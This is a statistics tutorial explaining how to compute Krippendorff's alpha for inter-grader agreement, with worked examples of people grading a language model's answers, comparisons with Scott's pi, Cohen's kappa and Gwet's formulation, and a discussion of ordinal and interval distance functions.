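# Measuring agreement among graders with Krippendorff's alpha

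## Why graders' agreement is measured, and how grading data are laid out

Krippendorff's alpha measures how much several people agree when they grade or classify the same things, correcting for the agreement expected by chance. Klaus Krippendorff, a communication scholar at the University of Pennsylvania, developed it around 1970 for research in which trained readers sort texts into categories. Language and AI researchers now use it too, for instance when people grade a model's writing.

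Suppose a company wants to know how well its language model answers customers' questions. It asks four people to grade six of the model's answers on accuracy (pass or fail) and clarity (1 to 5). Anyone who later uses these grades, perhaps to choose between two models, needs to know whether another four people, working from the same instructions, would have given the same grades. If not, the grades mostly reflect who happened to do the grading rather than the quality of the answers. Companies rarely hire a second panel to find out, so they rely on agreement within the first panel instead, because each pair of graders who grade the same answer is a small repetition of the exercise.

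A *grader* is a person or model that assigns grades, also called a rater, coder, observer or annotator. An *item* is one thing to grade, here one model answer, and many authors call it a unit. A *criterion* is one quality on which graders judge the items, such as accuracy or clarity.

Grades come in several kinds. *Nominal* grades are names without an order, such as labels for the type of error in an answer (a false fact, a faulty inference). *Ordinal* grades are ranks. A clarity score of 4 is better than a 3, and a 3 is better than a 2, but the two differences may not be equal. *Interval* grades are numbers with equal steps, like temperatures in degrees. Clarity scores look the same whether they are ordinal or interval, so the analyst has to decide how to treat them. This choice determines the distance function, the rule for how serious a given disagreement is. Every mismatch between nominal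 grades counts the same, but on the clarity scale a 1 against a 5 should count for more than a 4 against a 5. The choice makes no difference for pass or fail grades, because only one kind of disagreement is possible.

### The grader-by-item matrix

For the calculation, the grades go into a table with a row for each grader and a column for each item. Each criterion gets its own matrix, since alpha, as Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, specifies, applies to one variable at a time. The company's accuracy grades might look like this, with a dash wherever a grader gave no grade:

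| Accuracy | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 4 | Answer 5 | Answer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grader A | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail | – |
| Grader B | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass | pass |
| Grader C | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail | – |
| Grader D | pass | pass | fail | fail | – | – |

And these are the clarity grades:

| Clarity | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 4 | Answer 5 | Answer 6 |
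|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grader A | 4 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 2 | – |
| Grader B | 5 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Grader C | 4 | – | 3 | 5 | 1 | – |
| Grader D | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 | – | – |

The missing grades can differ between criteria. Grader C graded the accuracy of answer 2 but not its clarity. Only grader B reached answer 6, so B's grades for it can't be compared with any others and are left out of the calculation. The remaining grades are called *pairable*, meaning that at least one other grader graded the same item.

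Gaps like these are normal. Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, give an example in which five people read 40 newspaper articles about an election and graded how each portrayed the challenger, from 0 (a sure loser) to 3 (a likely winner). The matrix holds 159 of a possible 200 grades. Some gaps are deliberate. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), scientists graded individual points from reviews of papers in Nature-family journals. They judged each point's correctness, then the significance of the correct points only, then the evidence for points that were both correct and at least marginally significant. Among points from human-written reviews, 568 have two grades for correctness, 470 for significance and 353 for evidence.

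### Reliable grades can still be wrong

Agreement among graders is evidence of *reliability*, meaning that repeating the grading would produce much the same grades. It cannot settle *validity*, which is whether the grades are correct. Suppose all four graders believe a popular myth and pass one of the model's answers that repeats it. Another four people from the same population would probably pass it too, but the answer is still wrong. Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, make the same point about two observers of an event who share a prejudice. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, draw on 132 publications about annotation quality and ten interviews. They observe that teams often use agreement as their main sign of quality, and they call it a mistake to treat it as evidence of validity, because graders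 can all misread a concept or an ambiguous instruction in the same way.

Krippendorff, in *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, ranks three kinds of evidence that grades are reliable. The weakest is stability, whether one grader gives the same grades on a second pass. Replicability, whether different graders give the same grades, is stronger. Accuracy, whether grades match a trusted standard, is the strongest, but such standards are rare, and anyone who had one for every item would not need graders. Replicability is therefore usually the best evidence available.

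Reliability is conventionally considered at least a necessary condition for validity. Artstein (2017) argues in *Inter-annotator Agreement* that if the process does not yield consistent grades, nobody can expect the grades to be correct. Baden, Boxman-Shabtai and colleagues (2023) object in *Meaning multiplicity and valid disagreement in textual measurement* that this assumes a single right grade for every item. Some texts leave their meaning open, and some support two meanings at once. If a customer asks when "the war" ended without saying which war, the model's answer may be right on one reading and wrong on another, so graders can disagree without any of them making a mistake. Baden and colleagues call this valid disagreement, and they warn that narrowing the instructions until everyone agrees may hide a real property of the text.

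I think the objection holds, but alpha can't resolve it. A split over an ambiguous answer and a split from carelessness lower the coefficient equally. Replication separates them, because only disagreement over an ambiguous answer should recur with new graders.

### The grader who is always one point harsher

Agreement also differs from correlation. In the clarity matrix, grader D gives one point less than grader A to each of the four answers that both graded. Their grades rise and fall together, so their correlation is 1, but they never gave any answer the same grade. For this reason, James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement statistics for language research, cautions against reading correlation as agreement. Krippendorff (2004), in *Measuring the Reliability of Qualitative Text Analysis Data*, complains that this confusion is found throughout the literature on psychological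 testing.

That literature uses Cronbach's alpha, a statistic with a name confusingly similar to Krippendorff's alpha. Cronbach's alpha measures how consistently graders order and space the items, regardless of the absolute level of their grades, and it is also 1 for A and D. Krippendorff's alpha for the same four answers, with clarity treated as an interval grade, is 0.71.

Whether D's missing point matters depends on what the company does with the grades. If A and D both grade every answer and the company only wants to know which answers are clearer, D's harshness cancels out. If the company splits the answers between them to save money, every answer D grades looks a point worse for a reason unrelated to the answer. Hayes and Krippendorff accept Cronbach's alpha as a measure of the reliability of an average over graders, but when measuring the reliability of the grades themselves, they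 count systematic differences between graders as a failure.

### What is wrong with counting matches

The obvious measure of agreement is *percent agreement*, the share of grader pairs that gave the same grade. It is easy to compute and explain, but it can be high even when the grades are useless.

Suppose two graders each pass 90% of answers at random, without reading them. Both will pass an answer 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time and both will fail it 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time, so they will agree on 82% of the answers. That figure looks respectable, but the grades contain no information about the model. Agreement by chance rises as the grades become more lopsided. Artstein and Poesio work through a case in which 95% of the items belong to one category. Chance then produces 90.5% agreement, so two graders who agree on 90% of items have done slightly worse than chance. Artstein's later chapter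 gives a more extreme example, in which people search a text of some 19,000 words and symbols for passages about the renaming of genes. Two people who each marked 200 words and symbols, with no overlap, would agree on 98% of the text.

The number of available grades also distorts percent agreement. Two people who guess evenly between pass and fail will match half the time, while with three grades they will match a third of the time, and with five a fifth. So 55% agreement on accuracy is barely better than guessing, while 55% on clarity is well above it, and the two percentages cannot sensibly be compared.

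These are not just textbook worries. In the study of scientific reviews, the two scientists gave the same correctness grade to 84.7% of the points from human reviewers. Cohen's kappa, an older relative of alpha for two graders, was only 0.12. Working backwards from those two numbers, chance alone would have produced about 83% agreement by kappa's reckoning, almost exactly the situation of the two graders who never read anything. (Another coefficient, with a different idea of chance, comes to 0.81 on the same grades, which is why the definition of chance is still in dispute.)

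### Alpha in words

Alpha starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

*Observed disagreement*, D_o, is the average distance between grades on the same item. *Expected disagreement*, D_e, is the average distance between two grades drawn at random from the pairable grades, regardless of item. Alpha is the proportion of the expected disagreement that the graders avoided.

For the two graders who each pass 90% of answers at random, grades on the same answer differ 18% of the time. Grades drawn at random from the whole pile also differ 18% of the time, so alpha is 1 − 18/18 = 0. If they had read the answers, still passed 90% of them, and differed on 9%, alpha would be 1 − 9/18 = 0.5, while percent agreement would rise only from 82% to 91%.

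An alpha of 1 means that graders never differed on the same item. An alpha of 0 means that two grades on the same item are no closer than two grades on different items, so the grades bear no relation to the items. This zero is more useful than 0% agreement, which, as Hayes and Krippendorff point out, requires graders to differ on every item. That is unlikely unless they work together. Alpha is negative when graders differ more on the same item than chance would predict. This can happen by accident in a small sample, or systematically, as when one grader reads the clarity scale backwards and gives a 1 to the clearest answers.

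Alpha's generality comes from its history in content analysis, the systematic classification of newspapers, broadcasts and other texts. A 1988 comparison covered 43 agreement coefficients for nominal grades alone, most of them usable only with two graders. Krippendorff generalized several two-grader measures, among them Scott's pi for nominal grades and Spearman's rank correlation for ordinal ones, into a single family that takes any number of graders and allows missing grades. Lombard, Snyder-Duch and Bracken (2002), in *Content Analysis in Mass Communication*, examined 200 content analyses published between 1994 and 1998 and found that researchers still often relied on percent agreement. Hayes and Krippendorff wrote their 2007 article in response to Lombard and colleagues' call for a common standard, and supplied a program to compute alpha because the popular statistics packages could not.

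### Conditions on the data

Measuring agreement is useful only if the grading is run well. Hayes and Krippendorff require that graders work independently of one another and follow common instructions. The items should also be independent of each other and at least roughly a random sample of the material in question. The graders should be of a kind common enough to find elsewhere, because a result that only these four people could produce is not usefully reproducible.

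Most ways of breaking these rules raise alpha. Krippendorff's ATLAS.ti text lists several: recruiting close acquaintances or people with a stake in the result, training graders thoroughly without documenting it, letting them discuss how to read the instructions, and settling doubtful cases by consensus. Four engineers who built the model and discuss the hard answers with each other may reach a high alpha, but a stranger with the same written instructions might still grade quite differently.

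The sampling condition is easier to overlook. Artstein describes four people who graded the responses of a question-answering character from 1 (incoherent) to 5 (fully coherent), with an overall alpha of 0.786. About half of the responses were off-topic, because the character evaded questions it had probably not understood. Alpha was 0.794 on the on-topic responses alone and 0.097 on the off-topic ones. The graders could tell that the evasions were generally less coherent than the direct answers, which kept the overall alpha high, but they could not agree on which evasions were better than others. If the sample had contained only off-topic responses, the same people with the same instructions would have seemed to be guessing.

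## The agreement table and alpha for unordered grades

Krippendorff explains how to calculate alpha with an example of four graders, twelve items and five possible grades. Several statisticians have since reused these data, so they make a useful test for a spreadsheet or a program. For unordered grades, alpha should be 0.743.

Suppose the items are twelve faulty answers from the company's model and the grades are five types of error, numbered 1 to 5. The numbers are only names here, so every mismatch counts the same. (For ordered grades the distance function changes, but the steps below stay the same.)

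| Item | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grader A | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 | – | – | – |
| Grader B | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 5 | – | 3 |
| Grader C | – | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 1 | – |
| Grader D | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 1 | – |

The graders gave 41 of the 48 possible grades. They were unanimous on eight of the items that more than one of them graded. Items 2 and 8 have one dissenter each, item 6 has four different grades, and only grader B graded item 12.

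### Counting the grades

The first step is to count how many graders gave each grade to each item. This produces the agreement table, in which an empty cell means that nobody gave that grade:

| Item | Grade 1 | Grade 2 | Grade 3 | Grade 4 | Grade 5 | Grades on the item |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | | | | | 3 |
| 2 | | 3 | 1 | | | 4 |
| 3 | | | 4 | | | 4 |
| 4 | | | 4 | | | 4 |
| 5 | | 4 | | | | 4 |
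| 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | | 4 |
| 7 | | | | 4 | | 4 |
| 8 | 3 | 1 | | | | 4 |
| 9 | | 4 | | | | 4 |
| 10 | | | | | 3 | 3 |
| 11 | 2 | | | | | 2 |
| *12 (dropped)* | | | *1* | | | *1* |
| **Pairable total** | **9** | **13** | **10** | **5** | **3** | **40** |

Item 12 is excluded because it has only one grade, which cannot be paired with another. This leaves 40 grades. The column totals must also exclude item 12, so the total for grade 3 is 10, not 11.

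In the formulas below, n_uc is the number in the cell for item u and grade c, such as 3 for item 2 and grade 2. n_u is the row total, n_c is the column total, and n is the number of pairable grades, here 40.

The agreement table doesn't show who gave which grade, as Artstein and Poesio point out. Alpha doesn't need this information because it treats graders as interchangeable. Cohen's kappa does, because it calculates chance agreement from how often each grader uses each grade. The original matrix is still worth keeping to investigate why graders disagree. It shows that grader C was the only dissenter on items 2 and 8, which may mean that C reads the instructions differently.

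### The coincidence matrix

The next step is to compare the grades within each item. In a smaller example from Krippendorff, two graders, Meg and Owen, each sort ten items into categories 0 and 1. Meg gives the first item a 0 and Owen gives it a 1. Since the order of the graders doesn't matter, the pair goes into the coincidence matrix twice, once as 0–1 and once as 1–0. An item they both grade 1 adds 2 to the 1–1 cell. The matrix then sums to 20, the number of grades, whereas an ordinary cross-tabulation of the two graders would sum to 10, the number of items.

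With more graders, each item supplies more pairs. If an item has n_u grades, each of them pairs with the n_u − 1 others, which makes n_u(n_u − 1) ordered pairs. The calculation divides these pairs by n_u − 1 before adding them to the matrix. Three items show how this works:

- Item 1 has three grades, all 1s. They form 3 × 2 = 6 ordered pairs, all 1–1. Dividing by 2 adds 3 to the 1–1 cell.
- Item 2 has three 2s and one 3. They form 4 × 3 = 12 ordered pairs, of which six are 2–2, three are 2–3 and three are 3–2. Dividing by 3 adds 2 to the 2–2 cell and 1 to each of the other two, or 4 in all.
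- Item 6 has a 1, a 2, a 3 and a 4. They also form 12 ordered pairs, each falling in a different cell. Dividing by 3 adds 1/3 to each of the twelve cells, which again makes 4.

After the division, the total each item adds to the matrix equals its number of grades, because each grade has one unit of weight, split evenly among its comparisons. A grade on item 6 is compared with three others, so each comparison has a weight of 1/3. Only C and D graded item 11, so each grade there has one comparison, with a weight of 1.

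The eleven items together produce this matrix:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 7 | 4/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 9 |
| **2** | 4/3 | 10 | 4/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 13 |
| **3** | 1/3 | 4/3 | 8 | 1/3 | 0 | 10 |
| **4** | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 4 | 0 | 5 |
| **5** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | 9 | 13 | 10 | 5 | 3 | 40 |

The matches on the diagonal sum to 32, and the mismatches off the diagonal sum to 8. The row totals are 9, 13, 10, 5 and 3, the same as in the agreement table. Comparing them is a useful check because an error in the division usually changes a row total.

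Without the division, items with many graders would dominate. The eleven items supply 110 ordered pairs, 96 of them from the eight items with four grades. Item 11 has 5% of the grades but would have under 2% of the pairs. If all pairs counted equally, the mismatch rate would be 24 out of 110, or 21.8%. Giving every item equal weight would instead produce 18.2%, because item 11, with two grades, would count as much as item 6, with four. Alpha weights items by their number of grades, which gives 20%.

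### Observed and expected disagreement

That 20% is the observed disagreement. In general form, with δ_ck for the distance between grades c and k and o_ck for a cell of the coincidence matrix:

D_o = (1/n) × the sum of o_ck × δ_ck over all cells

For unordered grades, δ is 0 when the two grades are the same and 1 when they differ, so the sum is just the off-diagonal total:

D_o = 8/40 = 0.200

*Sparse Probability of Agreement* (2022) gives an item-by-item formula for the same quantity. It takes the share of each item's pairs that disagree and averages these shares, weighting each by the item's number of grades. The share is one half for items 2 and 8, one for item 6, and zero for the other eight. The three items with any disagreement have four grades each, so D_o is (4 × 0.5 + 4 × 1 + 4 × 0.5)/40, again 0.200.

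Half of the observed disagreement therefore comes from item 6. In *krippendorffsalpha*, a paper introducing a package for the statistical language R, Hughes (2021) calculates alpha for the same data with and without that item. Removing it raises alpha from 0.74 to 0.86. With so few items, one confusing answer can change alpha considerably.

Expected disagreement starts from the column totals. Imagine writing each of the 40 pairable grades on a slip of paper and putting the slips in a hat. Draw one, keep it out, and draw another. How often will the two grades differ? There are 40 × 39 = 1,560 ordered ways to make the two draws. If the first slip is one of the nine 1s, the second must be one of the 31 slips with another grade, which gives 9 × 31 = 279 ways to differ. The same count for the other grades gives 351, 300, 175 and 111, for a total of 1,216:

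D_e = 1,216/1,560 = 0.779

In general form:

D_e = (1/(n(n − 1))) × the sum of n_c × n_k × δ_ck over all pairs of grades

The n(n − 1) is there because the first slip stays out of the hat. This matches the way the calculation treats observed disagreement, which also compares each grade only with the others on its item and never with itself. Now the two numbers go into the formula for alpha:

α = 1 − 0.200/0.779 = 0.743

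The graders avoided about 74% of the disagreement that random pairing of their own grades would produce.

Comparing a program's output with this example to four decimal places can reveal small errors. The exact alpha is 0.7434, but Hughes's printed output is 0.7429. The gap seems to come from item 12, which has only one grade, a 3 from B. Hughes writes that the package ignores items with a single grade, but including this one reproduces the output exactly. There are then 41 grades, which form 41 × 40 = 1,640 ordered pairs. Of these, 1,276 differ, so D_e is 0.7780 and alpha is 0.7429. The error is tiny here, but it would grow in a study where many items have only one grade.

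### A shortcut from the agreement table

Nobody needs to build the coincidence matrix to get the answer. It shows which grades graders confuse with each other (here mostly 1 with 2 and 2 with 3), but the agreement table already holds everything that alpha requires. Krippendorff gives a formula that uses it directly. For unordered grades it has three parts:

1. For each item, multiply the counts of every two different grades, add up the products and divide by n_u − 1. Add the results for all items.
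2. Do the same multiplication with the column totals, without dividing.
3. Then α = 1 − (n − 1) × (result of step 1)/(result of step 2).

Only items with some disagreement matter in step 1, since a unanimous item has just one count above zero and all its products are zero. Item 2 gives 3 × 1/3 = 1, and so does item 8. Item 6 has six products of 1 × 1, which gives 6/3 = 2. The sum is 4. For step 2, the ten products of column totals (9 × 13, 9 × 10, 9 × 5 and so on) sum to 608. So:

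α = 1 − 39 × 4/608 = 0.743

The 4 and the 608 are half of the 8 and the 1,216 above because the shortcut counts each pair of grades in one direction only. Halving both numbers leaves their ratio, and so alpha, unchanged.

Squares save more work when there are many grades, as there is no need to multiply every two columns. The sum of mismatches in an item is (n_u² − the sum of its squared counts)/(n_u − 1). For item 6 that is (16 − 4)/3 = 4. For the column totals, n² minus the sum of squares is 1,600 − 384 = 1,216. In a spreadsheet, this takes one extra column for the items and one cell for the totals. *What is the ground truth?* (2021), a study of how well people agree when they label sounds, uses the corresponding formula for the coincidence matrix, where the number of mismatches is n minus the sum of the diagonal:

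α = 1 − (n − 1) × (n − the sum of o_cc)/(n² − the sum of n_c²)

With the example's numbers, this is 1 − 39 × 8/1,216, the same 0.743.

### Gwet's version

Most other agreement coefficients start from agreement, and people who know those may find alpha's language of coincidences and distances unfamiliar. Gwet, in *On Krippendorff’s Alpha Coefficient*, rewrites alpha in their form:

α = (p_a − p_e)/(1 − p_e)

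Here p_a is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. The denominator is the most by which agreement could exceed chance, and the numerator is the amount by which it did.

To get p_e, Gwet converts the column totals to the proportions 0.225, 0.325, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.075. Two random grades are both 1s with probability 0.225², both 2s with probability 0.325², and so on. These squares sum to p_e = 0.24.

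To calculate p_a, Gwet counts the matching ordered pairs for each item and divides by (n_u − 1) × r̄, where r̄ is the average number of grades per item, 40/11 = 3.636. Averaging the results over the eleven items gives p_a = 0.80. A unanimous item with four grades scores 12/(3 × 3.636) = 1.1, or 110% agreement, while item 11, also unanimous but with only two grades, scores 0.55. These scores are not true percentages because this version divides by the average number of grades instead of the item's own number, which gives more weight to items with more grades.

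The second step is a small correction. Gwet takes 1/(n r̄), with the letter n standing for the number of items in this formula, so the correction is 1/(11 × 3.636) = 1/40 = 0.025. The corrected agreement is a weighted average of 0.80 and perfect agreement:

p_a = (1 − 0.025) × 0.80 + 0.025 = 0.805

Then α = (0.805 − 0.24)/(1 − 0.24) = 0.565/0.76 = 0.743, as before.

The formula gives no obvious reason to raise the graders' agreement by 0.005. Gwet objects, in the handbook chapter *Agreement Coefficients for Nominal Ratings* (AgreeStat), that nobody has documented the need for the correction or explained why it should raise agreement rather than lower it. With only two graders and two items, the correction replaces p_a with 0.75 × p_a + 0.25, which looks like a large unearned increase.

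I think the correction is puzzling mostly because of where it is applied. Krippendorff also writes alpha in terms of agreement, but he keeps the observed agreement at 0.80 and lowers the chance agreement from 0.24 to 344/1,560 = 0.221. Chance agreement falls because the first grade drawn is not put back, which makes drawing the same grade again slightly less likely. Both versions give an alpha of 0.743, because Gwet's correction multiplies the observed disagreement by 39/40, Krippendorff's multiplies the expected disagreement by 40/39, and either change has the same effect on their ratio. The correction therefore compensates for a chance calculation in which a grade can match itself, and gives the graders no bonus for agreeing.

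### Scott's pi and the small-sample term

That chance calculation, with the first slip back in the hat before the second draw, belongs to an older coefficient. Scott proposed pi in 1955 for two graders and unordered grades, and Fleiss extended it in 1971 to any number of graders. Pi can use the same observed disagreement as alpha, 0.200. But there are now 40 × 40 = 1,600 ordered draws, and the extra 40 all pair a slip with itself, so the number of ways to differ is still 1,216:

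expected disagreement for pi = 1,216/1,600 = 0.76

π = 1 − 0.200/0.76 = 0.737

The gap between pi and alpha follows directly from this. Alpha's expected disagreement is n/(n − 1) times pi's, which makes 1 − α equal to (1 − π) × (n − 1)/n. Rearranging gives

α = π + (1 − π)/n

In the example, alpha is 0.7368 + 0.2632/40 = 0.7434. The extra term (1 − π)/n is never negative, so alpha is always at least as high as pi on the same data. The term shrinks as the number of grades n increases and as the graders get closer to perfect agreement.

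Three smaller data sets show how much it can matter. The first is the example of Meg and Owen. In the second, also from Krippendorff, Ben and Gerry sort twelve items into five categories. In the third, from a university lecture on annotation, *COSI 230B 2025 Lecture 10 IAA III* (2025), three people grade four items as positive or negative.

| Data | Pairable grades (n) | π | (1 − π)/n | α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
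| Three graders, four items | 12 | 0.3333 | 0.0556 | 0.3889 |
| Meg and Owen, ten items | 20 | 0.0476 | 0.0476 | 0.0952 |
| Ben and Gerry, twelve items | 24 | 0.6786 | 0.0134 | 0.6920 |
| Four graders, twelve items | 40 | 0.7368 | 0.0066 | 0.7434 |

Meg and Owen agree on six items out of ten, and the small-sample term doubles their coefficient to 0.095. This is hard to reconcile with the handbook chapter's view that the correction becomes almost insignificant once a study has about ten items. Still, both values are too low to justify trusting these grades. If pi were 0.8 with the same twenty grades, the term would add only 0.01.

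Moss (2024), in *Measures of Agreement with Multiple Raters*, states the same relation between alpha and pi and shows that it holds for other distance functions too. For studies in which every grader grades every item, however, Moss defines the total, n, as twice the number of graders times the number of items, and the factor of two seems to be a mistake. Meg and Owen gave 20 grades, and n = 20 turns their pi of 0.0476 into alpha's 0.0952, while n = 40 would give 0.071.

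The term is negligible in studies of ordinary size. Zapf, Castell and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring inter-rater reliability for nominal data*, simulated 81 combinations of items, graders, categories and levels of agreement. Their smallest studies had 50 items and three graders, or 150 grades, and their lowest true agreement was about 0.4, so the term could add at most about 0.004. The estimates of alpha and Fleiss's coefficient hardly differed.

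A much larger gap between the two in a program's output usually has another cause. For example, Gwet's software reports 0.7612 for Fleiss' kappa on the four-by-twelve data, compared with 0.737 for pi. Fleiss designed the coefficient for items with equal numbers of grades, so a program needs a rule for items with unequal numbers. Gwet's software gives every item the same weight, which raises the observed agreement from 80% to 81.8%, and it keeps item 12 when calculating chance agreement. Both differences disappear when no grades are missing.

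Artstein and Poesio describe alpha's expected disagreement as an unbiased estimate and pi's as a biased one. Both estimate how often two grades would differ if they came from the much larger set that graders like these might have given, of which the 40 grades are a sample. Drawing with replacement, as pi does, picks the same slip twice one time in forty. A slip never differs from itself, so pi's estimate comes out slightly too low.

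Alpha removes that source of error, but the estimate is unbiased only if the grades are independent, and grades on the same item usually aren't. Of the 1,560 draws without replacement, 110 pair two grades on the same item, and these agree more often than chance because the graders were looking at the same thing. Moss describes an alternative that compares only grades on different items and suggests, without testing it, that it might do better in small studies. In the four-by-twelve data, this leaves 1,450 draws, of which 1,192 pair different grades. Expected disagreement rises to 0.822 and the coefficient to 0.757, a change twice as large as the step from pi to alpha. The difference between alpha and this alternative shrinks as a study adds items, because same-item pairs make up a smaller share of the draws.

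## Ordered grades and the distance between them

Counting every mismatch equally suits types of error but not the company's clarity scores. Of the 24 pairs of grades on the same answer, eight match, 15 differ by one point and one differs by two. The panel looks reasonably consistent, yet nominal alpha for these grades is 0.197, not far above guessing, because it counts a 4 against a 5 as just as large a disagreement as a 1 against a 5.

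Treating all disagreements as equal is wrong for almost any use of the scores. Two graders who give an answer a 4 and a 5 both think it is clear, and if one adopted the other's grade, the average of a four-person panel would move by a quarter of a point. Two graders who give it a 1 and a 5 disagree about whether a customer could follow the answer at all, and the same change would move the average by a full point.

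The distance function puts a number on this. It is the δ_ck in the formulas for D_o and D_e, where it multiplies how often grades c and k occur together. Here are the three common versions:

- Nominal: δ_ck = 0 if c = k, and 1 otherwise
- Ordinal: δ_ck = (n_c + … + n_k − (n_c + n_k)/2)², where the first sum runs over the frequencies of all grades from c to k
- Interval: δ_ck = (c − k)²

With interval distances, a 4 against a 5 counts 1 and a 1 against a 5 counts 16. Only the relative sizes matter, because doubling every distance doubles both D_o and D_e and leaves alpha the same.

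Krippendorff also defines distances for less common scales. Ratio distances, ((c − k)/(c + k))², suit quantities with a true zero, such as durations, where a disagreement between 1 and 2 minutes is bigger than one between 59 and 60. Circular distances suit hours of the day, where 23:00 is close to 01:00. Bipolar distances suit scales with two opposite poles. On a scale from −2 to 2, a disagreement between −2 and −1 counts about twice as much as one between −1 and 0.

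Both observed and expected disagreement have to account for distance, because near misses are also common by chance. *Weighted Chance-corrected Agreement Coefficients* (Gwet, 2026) applies squared differences to the four-by-twelve data of the previous section to give partial credit for agreement based on distance. The graders then reach 97.4% weighted agreement, but random pairs of their grades reach 82.5%, so alpha is (0.974 − 0.825)/(1 − 0.825) = 0.849.

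### Working out the ordinal distances

Suppose now that the grades 1 to 5 in the four-by-twelve data are ranks rather than types of error. Their frequencies, from 1 to 5, are 9, 13, 10, 5 and 3. For the distance between a 1 and a 3, add the frequencies from 1 to 3, subtract half of the two end frequencies, and square the result:

(9 + 13 + 10 − (9 + 10)/2)² = 22.5² = 506.25

The subtraction makes sense if all 40 grades are lined up from lowest to highest. The 1s fill places 1 to 9, so their average place is 5. The 3s fill places 23 to 32, so their average place is 27.5. The difference is 22.5. Ordinal alpha is therefore interval alpha computed after replacing each grade with its average place in the line.

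The table gives all ten distances, along with how often each pair of grades occurs within items (from the coincidence matrix) and the product of their column totals:

| Grades | o_ck | n_c × n_k | Nominal | Ordinal | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 4/3 | 117 | 1 | 11² = 121 | 1 |
| 1 and 3 | 1/3 | 90 | 1 | 22.5² = 506.25 | 4 |
| 1 and 4 | 1/3 | 45 | 1 | 30² = 900 | 9 |
| 1 and 5 | 0 | 27 | 1 | 34² = 1,156 | 16 |
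| 2 and 3 | 4/3 | 130 | 1 | 11.5² = 132.25 | 1 |
| 2 and 4 | 1/3 | 65 | 1 | 19² = 361 | 4 |
| 2 and 5 | 0 | 39 | 1 | 23² = 529 | 9 |
| 3 and 4 | 1/3 | 50 | 1 | 7.5² = 56.25 | 1 |
| 3 and 5 | 0 | 30 | 1 | 11.5² = 132.25 | 4 |
| 4 and 5 | 0 | 15 | 1 | 4² = 16 | 1 |
| **Sum of o_ck × δ_ck** | | | **4** | **945.5** | **8.667** |
| **Sum of n_c × n_k × δ_ck** | | | **608** | **199,740** | **2,240** |
| **Alpha** | | | **0.743** | **0.815** | **0.849** |

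The last row uses the shortcut from the previous section with the distances added:

α = 1 − (n − 1) × (sum of o_ck × δ_ck)/(sum of n_c × n_k × δ_ck)

For ordinal grades this is 1 − 39 × 945.5/199,740 = 0.815.

### Why alpha rises, and when it doesn't

Alpha goes up here because the graders mostly confused neighbouring grades. Three quarters of their mismatches are between adjacent grades, compared with about half under random pairing. The average squared difference is 2.17 for their mismatches and 3.68 for random ones.

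Interval alpha can be lower than nominal alpha. It squares the distances between grades, so one grade far from the others can reduce it a lot. Grader C gave item 2 a 3, while the other three graders gave it a 2. If C had given it a 5, nominal alpha would hardly have changed (0.746), but interval alpha would have dropped from 0.849 to 0.737, slightly below nominal alpha.

Ordinal alpha is lower than interval alpha on these data because of the 5s. Nobody confused a 5 with any other grade, and interval distances put the 5s far from the 1s and 2s, which increases expected disagreement. Ordinal distances place them closer because there are only three 5s, which take up little room when all the grades are lined up in order. On the company's clarity scores, ordinal alpha is instead the higher of the two, at 0.798 compared with 0.772 for interval alpha, and both are far above the nominal alpha of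 0.197.

### Distances that depend on the sample

In the table, a disagreement between 2 and 3 counts 132.25 and one between 4 and 5 counts 16, about an eighth as much, although both pairs are one step apart. They differ only because the graders used 2 and 3 more often. Adding answers to the study also changes the distances. If all four graders gave a 2 to ten more answers, the distance between 1 and 3 before squaring would rise from 22.5 to 62.5, while the distance between 3 and 4 would stay at 7.5. A disagreement between 1 and 3 on an old answer would then count more, relative to one between 3 and 4, though no grade on the old answers had changed.

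Ordinal alpha behaves this way because ranks contain no information about the size of the steps. The number of grades between two ranks is therefore the only evidence of distance that doesn't rely on the numerals. Krippendorff demonstrates this by adding an unused rank between the 4s and the 5s, which leaves ordinal alpha unchanged. Interval alpha, however, would rise from 0.849 to 0.885 if the top grade were labelled 6 instead of 5, even if every grader's judgement stayed the same.

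Gwet objects that weights which depend on the sample have no straightforward interpretation, complicate the standard error and may worsen alpha's variance, though he doesn't test the effect on variance. His weights depend only on the number of steps between two grades, c and k. He counts the pairs of grades that can be formed from c, k and the grades between them. Adjacent grades give one pair, grades two steps apart give three, then six, then ten. On a five-point scale, he divides this count by ten and subtracts the result from one, so a one-step disagreement counts as 0.9 of full agreement and a four-step disagreement counts as zero.

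On the four-by-twelve data, the distances 1, 3, 6 and 10 give an observed sum of 7 and an expected sum of 1,641:

α = 1 − 39 × 7/1,641 = 0.834

For grades m steps apart, Gwet's distance is m(m + 1)/2, the average of m and m². His alpha therefore always falls between the alpha for plain differences (here 0.800) and the alpha for squared differences (here 0.849). Although his weights are called ordinal, they give every single step the same distance, which treats the grades as interval data rather than ranks. This added assumption makes the weights simpler to interpret.

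The choice matters most when graders use the scale unevenly. Suppose two graders score 21 answers. Both give one terrible answer a 1. The other twenty get only 4s and 5s, and the graders might as well be tossing coins: they agree on 4 for five answers, agree on 5 for five, and split on ten. Here are the results:

| Distance function | Alpha |
|---|---|
| Nominal | 0.146 |
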